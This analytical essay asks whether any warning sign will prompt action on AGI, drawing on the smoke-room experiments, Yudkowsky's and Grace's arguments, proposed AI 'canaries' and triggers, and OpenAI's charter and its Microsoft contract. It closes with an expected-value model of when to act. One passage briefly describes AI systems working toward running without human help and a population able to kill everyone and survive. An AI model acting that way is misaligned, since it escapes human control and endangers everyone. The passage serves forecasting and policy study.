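A forecaster whose probability of AGI within ten years has risen from 20% to 33% still has to decide whether to do anything differently. That depends partly on an action's downsides and how much it would help if AGI came. But people also hold back from acting on evidence they accept, because nobody around them is acting. Yudkowsky addresses this second problem in his argument about fire alarms, which starts with an experiment involving smoke.

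### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the researchers then let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

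If each of three students had independently had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%.

The actual figure was three groups out of eight, or 38%, which is what we would expect if each of the three people in a group had about a 15% chance of speaking up.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone stays calm, and each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. In his view, a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. A person who gets up when the bell rings knows that the others heard it too and won't wonder why.

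He offers a test for whether the same thing is happening with AGI. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and feels this is too uncertain to justify a policy they would otherwise support. They should imagine that everyone on Earth also believed 50%, and agreed that 50% was the right point to adopt the policy. If they would then no longer hesitate, their hesitation was not caused by uncertainty about when AGI would arrive.

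Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of a running AGI would produce that kind of agreement. He looked at what prominent scientists had said would convince them that AGI was imminent, and found three conditions. The first was that they could see how to build it with their current tools, which for most of them would happen only after somebody else had built it. The second was that their work stopped feeling difficult, which won't happen, because companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still hard. The third was that an AI seemed impressively smart in conversation, and he thought that an AI like that would already be AGI. (After ChatGPT came out, a reader pointed out that it seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether that made it AGI. On this condition Yudkowsky was probably wrong.)

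He also doubted that a sign would help the people who were waiting for one. While raising money for his research institute, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He expected institutions to behave similarly, since one that has put off all work until some unspecified event probably won't become competent when the event happens. He borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He suggested that anyone who still meant to start alignment work later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and publish it even if it was bad.

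### How much of the argument survives

Grace replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that fire alarms don't reliably do this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a ringing alarm. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a warden in a vest told them to leave. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to an evacuation expert Grace quotes, diners could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish their meals.

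She thinks alarms get people out of buildings for several reasons. They wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, and in a school or an office somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason they can cite for leaving, other than their own fear. All of these can work without common knowledge, which an alarm has trouble creating. Everybody has seen people ignore one, so nobody can be sure that the others agree it is time to go.

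Grace also argues that concern usually builds up by degrees. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. The LessWrong summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck*, calls Yudkowsky's picture "too discrete". Her historical examples support her. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, began with a few worried scientists and grew into the Asilomar conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed the worried ones until the end. Countries began to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had already been worried for some time.

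The psychology is also less certain than Yudkowsky suggests. The students who stayed in the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had hidden their fear. They suggested steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They may not have known their own motives, but Grace points out that people find it hard to do almost anything unusual in front of a group. She expects she would find it about as awkward to leave the room if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, though nobody would think her a coward for that.

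A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people are afraid of looking afraid. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed only they had heard it, while others believed one or four more people had heard it too. Those who thought others had heard it were slower to get help, even though the supposed bystanders couldn't see them hesitate. Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others had weakened participants' sense of personal responsibility.

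If this also happens with AGI, a government may do nothing because it assumes that another government, or the companies themselves, is already handling the problem. Common knowledge wouldn't solve this and could make it worse, because each government would then be certain that all the others knew.

Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better than his explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI. Well-known researchers disputed this within days, so anyone who acted on the claim could not have assumed that others accepted it. Yudkowsky had made an exception for AGI itself, but even that may not count as an alarm if AGI arrives gradually.

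His claim that people would stay in roughly the same state of uncertainty until very near the end has held up less well. The median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI has moved more than twenty years earlier since 2020. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, some people saw ChatGPT's release as having some features of an alarm, because public awareness rose and more people turned to AI safety afterwards. This response is closer to the gradual escalation Grace describes, though it doesn't show that the escalation is quick enough. She suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late.

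They also disagree about what follows from the lack of an alarm. Grace says that someone whose best guess was to do nothing shouldn't start acting just because no alarm is coming. She is right, since the absence of an alarm is not evidence that AGI is near. But it does rule out waiting until everyone agrees, so people need some other rule for when to act.

People could make a fire alarm for AI. Fire alarms exist because somebody chose a level of smoke, connected a detector to a bell, and wrote a rule about leaving the building. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that schools drill children to obey the bell. The person who writes the rule doesn't risk embarrassment, because they write it calmly, long before any fire. Grace recommends finding measurements of AI that leave little to personal judgement, and getting people in authority to agree beforehand on what they will do when a system reaches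 a given level.

### Triggers that people have set in advance

Several people and organisations have tried. In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed "canaries" in MIT Technology Review, named after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars, and AI doctors. He ruled out the Turing test because a machine that passed it would already be at human level, the same reason the strict commenter gave a few months later. He expected that once AI began to reach these milestones, people would still have plenty of time to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do.

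Self-driving cars have partly arrived. Companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, but only within set areas. The other two canaries are harder to judge. AI agents can choose data and train a smaller program for a task, but people usually supply the goal. Chatbots answer medical questions, but doctors still do most of the job. Etzioni set no thresholds, so people can argue indefinitely about whether each canary has collapsed. He also made nobody responsible for acting when one did.

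Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for choosing canaries in 2021. Researchers first ask experts which abilities AI still needs to reach some outcome, such as high-level machine intelligence. The experts then draw a map of these milestones together, with an arrow from each one to any others it would make easier. A milestone with many arrows leading out is a good canary, because reaching it should speed up progress in several places. For example, better long-term memory might have arrows to learning a job, carrying out long plans and keeping track of many people's wishes, while skill at a particular card game might have none.

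This gives a reason for each choice, which Etzioni's list mostly lacks. But the map is only as accurate as the experts' understanding of which milestones depend on which, and AI may reach a late milestone without passing the early ones. Cremer and Whittlestone offered their own maps to illustrate the method, so there is no official list of canaries to check against events.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND propose a milder response to their triggers. They suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should revise that assumption if AI systems prove able to complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Revising a plan takes little effort, so the triggers can be fairly loose.

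These triggers are still hard to apply. If an agent finished a three-week project once in four attempts, people could disagree about whether it had shown the capacity. The percentage of research done by AI depends on what people count. In a company where AI writes most of the code but people choose every experiment, AI might do 80% of the research by lines written and 20% by decisions made. Sarma and colleagues add that the AI companies are best placed to measure this but may be reluctant to share the figures, and that outsiders' guesses would be far less reliable. As the triggers stand, outsiders could not reliably tell when AI had passed the 50% mark.

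Their more useful advice is to base each kind of action on its own evidence. Safety and security measures should depend on what AI can do, and help for workers can depend on observed effects on jobs and productivity. They think investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about when AGI will arrive. They also warn that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s.

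#### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

The condition is a forecast, so it could apply before any rival had a prototype. But the charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI itself would assess the rival's odds and values. The company has not announced that any rival qualifies. The clause covers only a rival that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so it has probably lapsed if OpenAI's president is right that the company has already reached AGI.

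OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once made a declaration of AGI worth a lot of money. Under the early terms, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not cover AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and they extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models, including those that came after AGI, until 2032.

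OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, regardless of how far its technology advances. This appears to have removed the main financial effect of declaring AGI, so by the time Astra came out, much less depended on whether AGI had arrived. Nobody had established that it had. The companies were free to change the contract, and they did so because they found it awkward to have billions of dollars depend on a disputed word.

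#### A clear milestone that comes too late

A good trigger needs more than clear wording. Planned Obsolescence proposes "a completely self-sufficient AI population" as a less debatable milestone than AGI. This means AI systems with enough chips, power plants and robots to keep making copies of themselves if every human died. Planned Obsolescence's editor, Ajeya Cotra, thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that forecast crazy, which shows that the milestone exposes disagreements that the word "AGI" hides.

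AI self-sufficiency would be a terrible trigger. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this milestone would stop running too, so it marks the point at which they could kill everyone and survive. Cotra says people certainly shouldn't wait for it before putting safeguards in place. She finds it useful for identifying earlier signs to watch for, such as a misbehaving system that takes steps towards running without human help.

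### Working out when to act

Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular action would help. That also depends on what the action costs and how much it would save. Suppose it costs 1 unit and saves L units if AGI comes within ten years, but nothing otherwise. Acting is then worthwhile on average if the probability of AGI in that period multiplied by L is more than 1. At 20%, L must be above 5.

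The forecaster can also wait for a sign. On the invented numbers used earlier, a demonstration that meets the weak criterion appears in 60% of the worlds where AGI is coming and 30% of the others, and one that meets the strict criterion appears in 30% and 1%. Somebody who waits for the weak sign pays for the action in 36% of all worlds. AGI is coming in a third of those, or 12% of the total. For the strict sign the two figures are 6.8% and 6%. The average gain is therefore

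- acting at once: 0.20 × L − 1
- waiting for the weak sign: 0.12 × L − 0.36
- waiting for the strict sign: 0.06 × L − 0.068

| Policy | L = 3 | L = 6 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −0.40 | 0.20 | **1.00** |
| Wait for the weak sign | 0.00 | **0.36** | 0.84 |
| Wait for the strict sign | **0.11** | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Never act | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best policy changes from waiting for the strict sign to waiting for the weak one when L is about 4.9, and to acting at once when L is 8. A demonstration that meets only the weak criterion puts the probability of AGI at about 20.5%, which is enough to justify acting once L is above 1/0.205 ≈ 4.9. If no weak sign appears, the probability falls to 12.5%, but acting is still worthwhile if L is above 1/0.125 = 8. Above that threshold, the forecaster would act whatever happened and so gains nothing by waiting.

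The right criterion therefore depends on the action. Writing a contingency plan takes little effort compared with the loss it might prevent, so its L could easily be above 10, and there is no reason to wait for a sign. If a worldwide halt to the largest training runs prevented losses of only three times its cost, the strict sign would be the right trigger. The lenient and strict commenters of 2020 could both have been right about when to act if they had different actions in mind.

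#### When the strict sign comes late

The table assumes that the action works equally well whenever it starts, which flatters the strict criterion because its sign usually comes later. Suppose that action after a strict sign saves only half of L. The average gain from waiting for it becomes

0.03 × L − 0.068,

or 0.02 at L = 3, 0.11 at L = 6 and 0.23 at L = 10. At L = 6 the strict sign drops from second place to third, behind acting at once. At L = 3 it is still the best policy, but only just. If late action saves a quarter of L, the gain at L = 3 is −0.02, and the forecaster would do better never to act at all.

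In the fast world described earlier, a government that waited for the strict sign and then spent four years on its law would finish long after takeoff had ended. If the law saved nothing by then, the government would lose an average of 0.068 by waiting, regardless of the size of L.

The weak sign can also come late. If acting after the weak sign saves only 80% of L, the gain at L = 6 falls from 0.36 to about 0.22, barely more than the 0.20 from acting at once.

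False alarms favor the strict sign if they do more harm than wasting effort. Suppose people who have acted on one false alarm are slower to believe the next, and this doubles the harm of acting when AGI isn't coming. At L = 6, the weak sign is then worth 0.12 and the strict sign 0.28, while acting at once loses 0.60. If the strict sign also comes late enough to halve the savings, it is worth 0.10, nearly the same as the weak sign. A small change in any guess can then reverse the ranking, so the forecaster should put more effort into estimating how long the action takes than into arguing about the word "harbinger".

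The calculation also assumes that the action happens all at once or not at all, but governments can act in stages. A legislature could do the four years of preparation now, passing the law and setting up the body that enforces it, and provide that the expensive duties begin only when named outside judges certify a sign. Most of the cost would still come only after a sign, but without the long delay. The companies subject to the law should not be able to rewrite the condition the way OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite theirs.
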